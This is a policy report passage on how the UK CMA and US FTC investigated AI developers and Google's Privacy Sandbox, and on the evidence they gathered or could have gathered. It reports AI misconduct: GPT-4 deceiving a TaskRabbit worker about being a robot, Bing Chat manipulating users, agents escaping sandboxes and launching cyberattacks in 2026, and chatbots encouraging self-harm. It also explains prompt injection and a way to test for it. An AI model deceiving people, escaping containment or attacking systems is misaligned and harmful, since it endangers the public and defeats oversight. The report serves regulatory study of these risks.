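The unit's work on Google's Privacy Sandbox is a much more detailed example of how it could test a complicated system. The case concerned third-party cookies, small pieces of text that a company other than the website's owner stores in a visitor's browser. If an advertising company has code on both a shoe shop's website and a newspaper's, it can recognise the same browser on each and show the newspaper's reader an advert for the shoes. To protect privacy, Google planned to remove these cookies from Chrome and offer a set of replacement tools, the Privacy Sandbox.

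The CMA feared that Google's competitors would lose the information they needed to sell advertising while Google kept its own. It opened an investigation in January 2021, before the change took effect. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google to involve the CMA in designing the tools, test how well they worked and avoid favouring Google's own advertising business. Three members of the DaTA unit joined the case team. The CMA also approved Google's choice of ING Bank as an independent trustee to monitor some of the commitments (CMA, 2022). S-RM, a technical consultancy, supported the bank, according to the CMA's *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023).

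The CMA's *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2022) proposed an experiment with three groups. One would keep the cookies without using the new tools, another would have the tools but no cookies, and the last would have neither. Comparing the first two would show how much worse advertising became under Google's plan, and comparing the last two would show how much the tools helped.

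Companies buy most of this advertising in automated auctions while a page loads, which made it hard to test the effect of removing cookies. A company could ignore cookies when it made its own bids, but it couldn't stop its rivals from using them. It would then lose auctions to better-informed bidders, and the test would exaggerate the harm from removing cookies. Only Google could solve this, by switching off the cookies in Chrome for everyone in the auction.

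Google agreed to provide two versions of the experiment. In one, it left cookies on but labelled 7.5 percent of Chrome traffic for companies to treat as if they were gone. In the other, it removed cookies from another 1 percent, three quarters of which had the new tools. A further 1 percent kept cookies and served as the ordinary comparison group. The CMA said in its *Additional guidance to third parties on testing*, issued in October 2023, that it would probably give more weight to results from the traffic without cookies.

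The companies ran their tests in the first half of 2024. They measured outcomes such as publishers' revenue per advert shown, sales or sign-ups per dollar of advertising, and loading delays. Google and 24 other businesses sent reports to the CMA, and all but one included test results.

Publishers earned around 30 percent less per advert without cookies, even with the new tools, according to the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025). In Google's test, revenue on its main platform for publishers fell by 27 percent with the tools and about 40 percent without them.

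The CMA depended on Google for much of the experiment. Google assigned the browsers to groups, checked that the assignment was random, removed the cookies and ran one of the most important tests itself. But the CMA's staff understood the experiment well enough to find faults in it. Google's headline results left out traffic that its tools could not yet handle. The CMA obtained figures that included this traffic, and several of them were worse. Google also counted sales differently in the two groups, so some of the apparent fall in sales may have been sales that went unrecorded. And it ran its test before most competitors had begun using the tools, which probably lowered publishers' revenue in the group without cookies.

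Because of these and other problems, the CMA did not treat the results as precise estimates of the effects of Google's plan. Its staff could look for the same kinds of faults in an AI developer's safety tests, though the Privacy Sandbox work gave them little practice at designing such tests.

In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies, so the CMA never had to decide whether to allow it. Google said it would let users choose instead, then abandoned that idea in April 2025. The following month it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All fifteen respondents to a consultation objected, many of them worried that Google might change its mind again. The CMA (2025) released Google on 17 October 2025, on the grounds that its concerns had depended on the removal of cookies. Google announced the same day that it would retire several of the tools, including all three that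 the companies had tested.

### Recruitment and later changes

In 2022, Hunt wrote that hiring talented people had been somewhat easier than he expected. The chance to protect consumers and work with data nobody else could get appealed especially to people early in their careers. He had more trouble finding managers with technical knowledge and specialists who could learn competition law quickly. Sixteen months later, Hayter described losing such people to private firms. The eight funded posts for data scientists and engineers suggest the CMA wanted considerably more of them than it had.

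By November 2023, Karen Croxson had succeeded Hunt as head of data and technology. According to Kumar (2023) in *AI foundation models bring benefits, but risks call for strict monitoring*, she told a London conference that the CMA would need to develop its capabilities further as more companies adopted AI. The agency's wider priorities later moved towards economic growth. In the *Annual Plan 2025 to 2026*, the CMA's interim chair called the government's growth mission vital and wrote that the CMA was looking for ways to contribute to it.

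By January 2025, the unit had become the Data, Technology and Insights Directorate and was recruiting again. The CMA's *Data Scientist* advertisement offered £46,000 to £49,950 a year, plus an allowance of up to £4,750. An experienced machine-learning engineer could earn several times as much at a leading AI developer.

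## How the CMA reviewed foundation models in 2023

The CMA launched its review of foundation models on 4 May 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March, the British government had asked regulators to apply five general principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, to AI in their own fields. In the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a short launch document, chief executive Sarah Cardell and chair Marcus Bokkerink said they wanted to start early because the internet and smartphones had also brought optimism, and a burst of new companies can end in concentrated markets and unhappy consumers.

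The review had three themes: competition among the companies that develop foundation models, the models' effect on other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection.

Cardell and Bokkerink left safety, security, privacy, copyright and human rights to the government and other regulators. The CMA also set aside artificial general intelligence, and it considered alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its designers intend, only where problems could hurt consumers. For example, its review covered a chatbot giving a shopper false information about a product, but not one explaining how to make a nerve agent.

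The CMA's legal remit made this a natural choice, but the government had announced its AI taskforce only the month before and had hardly any experts to work on the subject.

### Staff and evidence

Between 15 and 20 people worked on the review, according to Hayter. Their combined work equalled that of about 10 full-time staff over four months.

Hayter did not say how many of them came from the DaTA unit, and the CMA doesn't seem to have published a breakdown. The unit's horizon scanners had already been briefing colleagues on AI. The technical chapters cover subjects such as how to compress a model after training, which suggests that the unit's specialists took part.

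The CMA's plan for gathering evidence included published research, short requests for information and meetings, but not testing models. The reviewers heard from more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others. The review was not a formal market study, so the CMA depended on companies to answer voluntarily.

The CMA published its full report, *AI Foundation Models*, on 18 September 2023. The 128-page report does not describe the CMA testing any model.

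The CMA's review included a table of scores on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The CMA compiled the table from scores reported by developers and other outside parties. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 78.5, Google's PaLM 2 scored 78.3 and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 68.9. The test conditions varied. For example, Anthropic had Claude 2 reason step by step before answering, which often raises scores. One score for Falcon, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, came from Meta, a competitor. GPT-4's lead of about 8 points is probably too large for such differences to explain, but the 0.2-point gap between Claude 2 and PaLM 2 is too small to show which model is better.

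The CMA could have run this benchmark, MMLU, itself. If each of the roughly 14,000 questions took 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), running it would have cost about $300 at OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4 of $0.03 per thousand tokens. The staff could also have downloaded Llama 2, whose 70 billion weights fit on two 80-gigabyte processors. But this would have added little on the competition themes, because the CMA wanted to know whether a few companies were ahead, and the published scores were good enough to show that.

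Second-hand evidence was less satisfactory for establishing how a product had behaved. Journalists reported that an early version of Microsoft's Bing Chat had tried to manipulate its users. The CMA repeated the reports but noted that it had not verified them. CMA staff with a Bing account could have tried to reproduce the behaviour in February, but by the time the CMA repeated the reports it was probably too late, because Microsoft had limited the length of conversations.

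The most striking example of deception in the CMA's report came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Before the public had access to the model, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. The CMA pointed out that the testers did not have the final version, which had extra safeguards.

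### From training to barriers to entry

Much of the report is about what a company needs to build a foundation model. In the first stage, pre-training, a developer breaks text into tokens, and the model adjusts its weights as it learns which tokens tend to occur together. This takes hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of data, and usually hundreds or thousands of specialised processors running for days or weeks. The second stage, fine-tuning, is optional and uses a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. A developer might train the model on legal documents to make it better at legal work, or have people rate its answers and train it to give the kind they prefer.

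To assess barriers to entry, the CMA asked whether a new company could get the computing power, data, staff and money it needed on fair terms.

Computing power looked like the hardest to get. The CMA collected cost estimates from several publications, and they are now historical figures.

| Model | Nvidia A100 processors and training time | Estimated computing cost | Implied price per processor-hour |
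|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 1,024 for 34 days (estimated) | $1.3 million | $1.60 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights (Meta) | 2,048 for 21 days | $4 million | $3.90 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 4,480 for 90 days | $100 million | $10.30 |

The estimates are rough. In the last column, which is calculated from the two before it, the price of an hour on the same type of processor varies more than sixfold. At the price implied for LLaMA, Megatron-Turing would have cost about $38 million. The CMA's conclusion doesn't depend on which figure is right, because either is a lot for a new company to spend before it has anything to sell. OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million to develop GPT-4.

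Fine-tuning was far cheaper than pre-training. Researchers made the chatbots Vicuna, Alpaca and Koala for $300, $600 and $100 respectively, but all three were adaptations of Meta's LLaMA. A small company could do the same only as long as someone else kept paying for pre-training and releasing the resulting models.

Even a company with money could struggle to get specialised chips. In the short version of its report, the CMA described demand for them as very high relative to supply. A developer without its own data centre could rent from a cloud company, which often meant committing for one or three years and waiting six to nine months. Only a few developers had formed partnerships that gave them cheaper and quicker access, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic had with Google. None of the three biggest cloud companies offered Nvidia's A100 chips in the UK.

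Concerns about data were more speculative. Some researchers expected developers to use up the supply of high-quality public text within three years, which would favour companies with their own data. Search engines might have a particular advantage, because websites want to appear in search results and so are less likely to block their crawlers. One stakeholder estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to the standard of a search engine's index would cost tens of millions of dollars.

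Feedback from users might also help the leaders stay ahead. Two stakeholders told the CMA that user feedback hardly mattered, because developers could not feed it directly into a model. But a company with many users had not yet seen the value of extra feedback decline. The CMA left the question open. Only a developer could settle it, by training versions of a model with different amounts of feedback and comparing them.

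In 2023 the CMA also recorded a suggestion that models that write code could help their developers build better models, listing it among the "speculative views" it had heard. AI now writes most of the leading developers' code, so the idea deserves more attention from a competition authority than it got then.

The CMA had experienced the shortage of skilled people first-hand. In 2021, industry hired 65 percent of new AI PhDs, up from 41 percent in 2011. Engineers could learn to pre-train large models only where the computing power was, mostly inside companies, so a regulator that wanted such engineers would have to hire from the firms it was studying.

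### Open and closed models

The CMA counted 160 foundation models using a Stanford University database. It classed 68 as open, meaning that anyone could get the weights, but the best models were not among them. It classed another 31 as partly accessible, for example through an API, and 60 as closed to outsiders. (These add up to 159.)

Open models can help competition because they spare a new company the cost of pre-training. But developers can restrict their use through licences. Meta allowed the original LLaMA to be used only for research. The Llama 2 licence permitted commercial use but excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The CMA also quoted an FTC warning about firms that attract customers with open products and later close them.

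Openness also affects what a regulator can examine. The DaTA unit could have downloaded many of the 68 open models and studied their internals without any legal power. It could have sent prompts to the partly accessible ones, but would have needed the developers' help to examine the other 60. The CMA did not make this connection, though it recommended finding ways for regulators to "audit, interrogate and understand" foundation models.

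The CMA returned to safety here despite the decision to exclude it. It acknowledged that open models might be good for competition and also easier for criminals to misuse. It also accepted that competition might not produce enough investment in safety, in which case wider regulation might be necessary. This view is sensible, but the review does not estimate how large either problem was.

### Effects on other markets

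A company that sells access to its model may also compete with its customers. Microsoft, for example, let Adobe offer a plug-in for Bing's chatbot while the two companies competed in office software. According to the CMA, such a supplier has a reason to cut off its rivals or give them a worse service if the profit from monopolising the customers' market exceeds the income from licensing the model. In 2023 companies were still working out how to make money from AI, so nobody could compare the two amounts with much confidence.

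An investigator would normally look for this conduct in contracts, prices and emails. They could also test the model by sending the same prompts to the version sold to competitors and to the supplier's own product, then comparing the speed and quality of the answers. An ordinary competition case could therefore give the CMA a reason to do an empirical audit.

The outcome was hard to predict in the search market, for example. The CMA reported that ChatGPT might threaten Google's position, or that Google might use the same technology to strengthen it, and did not choose between the two possibilities.

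### False answers and missing measurements

On consumer protection, the CMA concentrated on hallucinations, or false outputs, which can contradict either a text the user has supplied or facts about the world. Researchers had found both kinds in GPT-4. When it summarised medical notes, it included a body mass index, although the notes did not give the patient's weight. It also gave the wrong gate for a McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

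Nobody knew how often foundation models produced false information in ordinary use. HaluEval, a benchmark paper, estimated that ChatGPT made up unverifiable information in response to about 11.4 percent of queries. OpenAI's evaluation showed that GPT-4 was more factual than its predecessors, but NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that it produced more misinformation than GPT-3.5.

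The CMA correctly concluded that a model can be more accurate on average and still have new faults, but the tests by OpenAI and NewsGuard also measured different things. OpenAI checked whether the model answered hard questions correctly, while NewsGuard checked whether it would write a false story on request. OpenAI's test is much more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot which pushchair is safest.

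Many users trusted generative AI too much. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 26 percent of people in the UK had used it, and 43 percent of those users thought it always gave factually correct answers. Developers displayed warnings, but the CMA found little research on whether the warnings worked. OpenAI had suggested that greater accuracy could make this problem worse, because people stop checking a model that is usually right.

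The CMA also worried that customers had no good way to compare models. There were many benchmarks but no accepted standard. Test questions could leak into the training data and inflate a model's score. One developer called human raters the "gold standard", but results are hard to compare when the raters and their instructions differ. Vicuna's developers used GPT-4 as the judge and claimed that their model had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality.

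The difficulty of comparing chatbots' accuracy is a competition problem as well as a consumer one. A retailer that can't tell which of two chatbots makes up fewer facts will probably choose on price or brand, which gives developers less reason to reduce errors. The CMA wanted academics and independent auditors to have enough access to develop better measures of accuracy. It did not try to develop any itself, although its DaTA unit had worked on detailed plans for testing Google's Privacy Sandbox the year before.

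### Seven principles, and a test of one

The CMA ended the report with seven proposed principles, which Conventus Law's *Guiding the Development of AI* lists by name. In plain words, they are:

- Accountability: developers and the businesses that use their models should answer for what the models produce.
- Access: companies should be able to get the data, computing power, staff and money they need without undue restrictions.
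- Diversity: there should continue to be different kinds of models, both open and closed.
- Choice: businesses should have several ways to use foundation models.
- Flexibility: customers should be able to switch models or use more than one.
- Fair dealing: powerful companies should not favour their own products unfairly or force customers to buy products together.
- Transparency: people and businesses should know the risks and limits of what they are using.

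Testing a model would help most with the principle of transparency. Suppose a developer sells a model that answers shoppers' questions about returns. The developer tells online shops that the model follows their returns policies accurately, but its own tests have found that one answer in ten is wrong.

To show that the developer had broken the principle, the CMA would need to know what the developer told the shops, how the model performed and what the developer knew. The CMA could easily find out what the shops were told, because any of them could hand over the sales material.

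In 2023 the CMA had the staff to measure how often a foundation model answers questions about returns policies incorrectly, and it needed no special powers to do so as long as it could open an account. Its staff could have given the model 200 published policies, asked five questions about each and checked the 1,000 answers against the text. If 100 were wrong, the true error rate for similar questions would probably be between 8 and 12 percent. At five minutes an answer, the checking would have taken one person a little over two weeks.

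Finding out what the developer knew would have been harder. The CMA would have needed the internal test results, and a company taking part in a voluntary review could have left them out. The CMA would probably have had to open an enforcement case to demand them.

The CMA's principles had no legal force, so it could not punish a company for breaking one without showing a breach of consumer or competition law. Consumer law covers dealings between businesses only if they are directly connected with sales to consumers, so a developer that supplied a model to shops might argue that the shops were responsible. The CMA called this the "many hands" problem and advised every company in the chain to check its own obligations.

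Testing a model would be of little use for most of the other principles. To find out whether a cloud company was denying processors to a rival, the CMA would read contracts and records of how many each company received, which was the kind of work it had done for years.

### Was it worth doing?

Hayter defended the early start in his letter to the Lords committee, writing that the CMA wanted to do its thinking in advance, "rather than waiting for problems to emerge". This is a good argument, because the reviewers identified computing power and partnerships as likely problems less than a year into the market's boom, and did so with few people. In February 2024 the committee warned that the largest AI companies might gain too much influence over regulation, and urged the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy.

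A critic could argue that the CMA reached few firm conclusions. It repeatedly said it was too early to tell, and much of its evidence came from companies with a stake in its findings. On consumer protection, where its staff could have produced new evidence with little effort, it mostly summarised other people's research.

Some developers welcomed the principles. Meta published *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) through its Open Loop policy programme. In the report, Chris Yiu, Meta's policy director for northern Europe, presented cooperation as a way to deliver innovation and growth. Meta benefits if regulators regard open models as good for competition, and voluntary principles cost a company much less than binding rules.

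### The 2024 update and the partnership inquiries

The CMA published an update to its *AI Foundation Models* on 11 April 2024 and a longer technical report five days later. It reduced its seven principles to six. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* lists all the earlier principles except flexibility, which overlapped with choice.

The CMA sounded more worried than it had in 2023. It had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It named three main risks. Companies that controlled chips, data or other inputs might withhold them from competitors. Companies with strong positions in markets such as search or phones might steer customers towards their own AI. Partnerships might make both problems worse.

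By then the CMA had begun to look at individual partnerships under merger law, while the FTC studied some of the same deals. In a merger inquiry, the CMA first considers whether one company has gained enough control over another for the deal to count as a merger. The lowest level of control that qualifies is "material influence" over the other company's policy. The deal must also pass a test based on UK sales or market share.

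| Companies | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Not a merger: no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | A merger, but not a threat to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside the rules: UK sales and market share too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Not a merger: no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Not a new merger: no change in the level of control |

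The Inflection case was unusual because Microsoft hired most of the company's staff, including two of the founders, and licensed its technology without buying the company. Microsoft argued that hiring people was normal business and should not count as a merger. The CMA disagreed, which set a useful precedent for similar deals later, but it cleared the transaction because Inflection was a weak competitor with few British users.

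The inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI took about 15 months. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since its first investment in 2019 and asked whether Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control. OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft for computing power, but that dependence had fallen by early 2025. The CMA decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. It stressed that this decision was about jurisdiction and did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

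For these inquiries, the CMA needed evidence about investments, voting rights, contracts and the supply of computing power. It could determine who controlled OpenAI without knowing what the company's models could do.

### The CMA's AI work since 2025

The CMA has not repeated the review on the same scale. On its *AI Foundation Models* case page, the CMA describes its monitoring of AI as part of its wider work, with attention to investment, productivity and growth as well as competition and consumers. Bokkerink, who had launched the review with Cardell, left in January 2025 when the government wanted a chair more focused on growth. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, replaced him as interim chair.

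Since then, AI has come up mainly in cases about large companies' existing markets. In July 2025 the CMA finished a separate investigation of cloud computing, already under way at the time of the 2024 update, and found that competition was not working well. This finding bore directly on the supply of computing power, which had worried the reviewers. In October 2025 the CMA brought Google's search business, including its AI-written summaries but not its Gemini assistant, under the special rules of the DMCC Act. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of those summaries.

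## What the FTC has demanded from AI developers, 2023 to 2026

In the second week of July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand ordering it to answer questions, according to Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023). The CMA was asking companies for voluntary answers that summer. FTC investigations are normally secret, but the Washington Post published a partly redacted copy of the demand on 13 July. It is 20 pages long, with 49 multipart questions and requests for 17 classes of documents.

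The FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had violated Section 5 through unfair or deceptive practices, either in handling personal data or in putting consumers at risk, according to *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm Mintz. The risks to consumers included ChatGPT damaging someone's reputation with false statements. The agency also wanted to decide whether to seek money from OpenAI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

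A campaign group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had filed a 46-page complaint about OpenAI in March. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that the group added a supplement three days before the leak, complaining that the FTC had never acknowledged the original. It is unclear whether the complaint prompted the investigation, or who wrote the questions, though Nguyen had said in March that her staff helped to draft such requests. Some questions covered subjects that few lawyers in 2023 would have known without technical help, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes a model ignore its instructions.

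### The 2023 questions, and how staff could check the answers

The FTC asked OpenAI to describe the data it had used to train each large language model since mid-2020, how it had obtained the data and how it had vetted the sources. OpenAI also had to list the websites, outside suppliers and scraping tools (software that copies web pages) it had used, according to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023). A full answer would have given the FTC information that wasn't public, because OpenAI had left GPT-4's main data sources out of its report on the model, although it had published those for GPT-3 in 2020.

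Staff could check much of this from records, because a company that buys a dataset has a contract and an invoice. It would be harder to check how well OpenAI had removed personal information, which the company had publicly said it did "where feasible", according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*. To do so, the FTC would need a sample of the data. If staff searched 10,000 documents chosen at random and found private phone numbers in 50, they could estimate that about one document in 200 still contained one. They could do all this without running the model, but they would have to prompt it to find out whether it would give a stranger one of those numbers, because a model doesn't repeat everything in its training data.

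The FTC asked for details of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model using people's ratings of its answers. The developer trains a second model to predict the ratings, then adjusts the first to give answers that are likely to score well. The FTC also asked about the people involved and how OpenAI supervised them. An answer would contain the reviewers' instructions, their employers' contracts and perhaps figures on how often they disagreed. OpenAI had published some of this information for an earlier model. It had hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on the better answer about 73 percent of the time.

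If the documents showed that reviewers were told to prefer confident answers, staff would have a plausible explanation for a chatbot that states falsehoods confidently. Staff could also read a few hundred pairs of answers and see whether they agreed with the reviewers' choices. To find out what the model had learned from those choices, they would have to run it, and ideally compare it with a version from before it was trained on them.

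The FTC's questions about risk were the closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. OpenAI had to explain how it would "assess risk and safety before the Company releases a new Large Language Model Product" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). An answer would list the tests, their results and the people who approved a release. FTC staff could compare the test dates with the release date and search for emails in which a manager overruled a tester. If OpenAI handed over the prompts and outputs from its tests, staff could rescore the outputs without access to the model. Rescoring would reveal overly generous scores, but not a danger that OpenAI had never tested for or a test that the testers abandoned too early.

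In a related question, the FTC asked for complaints about specific "safety challenges". ArentFox Schiff explains that the phrase came from OpenAI's document on GPT-4's risks, which covered false answers, bias, weapons and the discovery of security flaws in software. So the FTC was already asking about dangerous capabilities in 2023, but complaints are a poor way to learn about them, because someone who gets working instructions for a weapon is unlikely to complain to OpenAI.

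Complaints are more useful as evidence when a model makes false statements about people. In April 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. The FTC asked OpenAI for reports of this kind and its procedures for handling them, and asked whether it treated public figures differently. FTC staff could contact the people who complained and compare OpenAI's records with complaints sent to the agency.

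FTC staff could not work out from this how often ChatGPT defamed people, since most people never see what a chatbot tells strangers about them. But staff could have measured it without OpenAI's help. For example, they could have chosen 500 people with well-documented lives and no criminal record, and asked ChatGPT whether each had ever been convicted of a crime. Ten false accusations would suggest a rate of between 1 and 4 percent for similar people and questions. OpenAI also kept some older models available through its API, so staff might have been able to test a version from before the demand.

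Plug-ins, which were new in 2023, connected ChatGPT to other companies' services so that it could search for flights or restaurant tables. The FTC asked how OpenAI tested and audited them, what the other companies could do with users' data, and whether anyone had carried out a prompt injection attack. Staff could check the restrictions on data by reading contracts and audit reports. To test whether an attack worked, an investigator could have hidden an instruction in a web page, asked ChatGPT to summarise the page through a plug-in and checked whether it followed the instruction. This would have cost $20 a month, because OpenAI had opened plug-ins to subscribers in May.

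One group of the FTC's questions concerned a bug that, in March 2023, had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. The FTC wanted to know how many people the bug had affected and how OpenAI had responded. Running the model would not have helped answer these questions, because the fault was in ordinary software around the model and the evidence was in server logs. The FTC had brought scores of data security cases by then, so this part of the investigation would have been familiar work.

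The FTC also requested all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about the accuracy of its products, and any research into what consumers understood about them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. Two months later, the CMA reported that it had found little research on whether warnings to users worked. If OpenAI had unpublished research on this, the FTC was in a much better position than the CMA to get it.

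### What came of it

The FTC does not seem to have announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close the case. We can't infer much from this about what it found, because many investigations end without action and the agency only sometimes publishes a letter when it closes one. It may publish parts of what it collects "from time to time" when that would serve the public interest, but it does not seem to have done so here.

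The change of administration may also have affected the OpenAI investigation. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". If the OpenAI investigation was still open, the review would have included it.

There is therefore no public evidence of how thoroughly OpenAI answered, or whether anyone at the FTC compared the answers with a model's behaviour. The agency may have run all, some or none of the cheap tests described above.

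### Senator Cruz's objections

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the FTC had gone too far. On 11 September 2023 he sent FTC chair Lina Khan eight questions and gave her until 25 September to answer. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published, Cruz admits that ChatGPT helped draft it.

Much of the letter was about training data. FTC staff had told the committee in June that they were looking for ways to determine whether such data was biased or contained misinformation. Cruz asked whether the agency planned to evaluate the data or its sources, what would make it move from reviewing a model's outputs to analysing its inputs, and for the technical and legal details. He feared that the FTC would end up policing speech, because the US constitution protects most of the text in question.

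This is a strong objection to any search for misinformation. GPT-3's training data was about 500 billion tokens, or roughly a billion pages. Software can find phone numbers in a sample of those pages by their format, but falsehoods have no common format to search for. An official would have to decide what was true, and Congress does not appear to have given the FTC that job. But the objection is weak against the questions about OpenAI's advertising, its leak of payment details and its removal of personal information.

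Cruz also argued that the FTC had traditionally pursued harm caused by how a product is used, not how it is designed. He compared the demand to regulating the design of mobile phones to stop unwanted sales calls. His account seems too narrow, because the FTC had for years brought cases over inadequate security, which can result from bad design decisions such as storing customers' passwords without protection.

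He also asked whether the FTC had grounds to believe that OpenAI had violated Section 5 before it issued the demand. By the letter's own account of the law, the agency needed only a reason to believe that the recipient had evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice. It needs grounds to believe that someone is breaking the law when it files a case. If it had to meet that standard before asking questions, it could rarely investigate.

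No reply from the FTC seems to be public. Cruz had also asked whether the commissioners voted on the OpenAI demand or staff relied on an existing general authorisation. In November 2023 the FTC streamlined its process for issuing demands in AI investigations, Compliance Week reported. Staff could then get a demand approved by one commissioner, without first seeking a vote of the full Commission.

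### Studies of partnerships and companion chatbots

The FTC was also studying the AI market more broadly. On 29 June 2023, two weeks before the OpenAI demand became public, staff from the OT and the Bureau of Competition published a short post on the agency's website about competition in generative AI. They identified data, skilled people and computing power as the inputs a new company would need, and described how an established firm might withhold them or tie its AI to its other products. The CMA identified similar inputs in September. The FTC's post required nothing from any company, but it is one of the few pieces of AI work that the agency openly credited to the OT.

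The first compulsory study began in January 2024, when the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Khan announced the orders at the OT's conference on AI. In the cover letter, the FTC (2024) described the subject as the recipient's "investments and partnerships with respect to Generative AI". The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff asked for the agreements, the reasons for them, the investors' rights to influence decisions such as product releases, and the companies' own analyses of the effect on competition.

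The FTC published its staff report in January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to use technology exclusively. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investing company's own cloud services. The partners also shared confidential technical and financial information. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a developer to change cloud supplier and for its competitors to get computing power.

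OT staff evidently contributed substantially to the study, since they explained it in a separate post on the technology blog. As in the CMA's merger inquiries, the important evidence was in contracts and internal papers, and nobody needed to test a model. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from part of the report.

Under Ferguson, the FTC used the same kind of order to ask about the behaviour of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. It sent the orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, in September 2025. Parents had recently sued some of these companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. The FTC required all seven to explain how they monitored for harm before and after release, how they created and approved characters, and what they told users about the risks. Recipients could tell FTC staff if they had already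 given the same information in response to another order or CID, so OpenAI may have been able to reuse some of its 2023 answers.

A company might report that its testers held 2,000 conversations while posing as a depressed fifteen-year-old, and that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in six of them. FTC staff could check that count against the transcripts, or open their own accounts and repeat the test. But someone may talk to a companion chatbot every night for months, and safeguards that work at first may fail after weeks of use. The companies' records of real conversations would probably be better evidence of such failures than a short test by the FTC.

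It is unclear what the OT contributed to this study.

### The 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. This was the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as writing and running software, without a person directing each one. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Anthropic had also reported that its agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over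 potential AI risks*.

The investigation may not have begun with those incidents. The FTC opened it during the summer, according to CBS News, and Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A senior FTC official told Reuters only that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the attack made the matter more urgent. If Walker is right, the FTC started with a different concern about the companies' products, which it has not disclosed.

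Ferguson has publicly echoed the view that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, but he has also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. The companies' internal test results would help FTC staff settle both issues by showing whether executives were more or less worried in private than in public.

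Two days before the FTC's confirmation, OpenAI announced that it would halt the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests. In 2023 the FTC could ask OpenAI to describe how it decided whether a model was safe to release. After the announcement, it could also request evidence about a specific decision, which involved test results and presumably a good deal of argument among the staff.

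The demands of 14 October went only to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Curi, the FTC planned to send others to outside AI organisations later and to make executives testify. It sent the demands for testimony first, to Anthropic executives on 26 October, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received them, but did not name the companies.

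Testimony can fill some of the gaps in a set of documents. An investigator who finds that a company cut a safety test short can ask the executive in charge why, and what the testers expected to find. The answers are under oath, and a follow-up question takes seconds. But the executive may know less about the model than the engineers who ran the test.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is likely to receive a later demand. It grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that examined GPT-4 before its release. The FTC official told Reuters that the agency planned to seek information from METR as well as from the developers. This could be one of the most useful demands in the investigation, because an evaluator may have prompts, transcripts and results that a developer did not choose or score, and may have recorded what the developer refused to let it test. The FTC would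 still be relying on someone else's evaluation, but not one conducted by the company under investigation.

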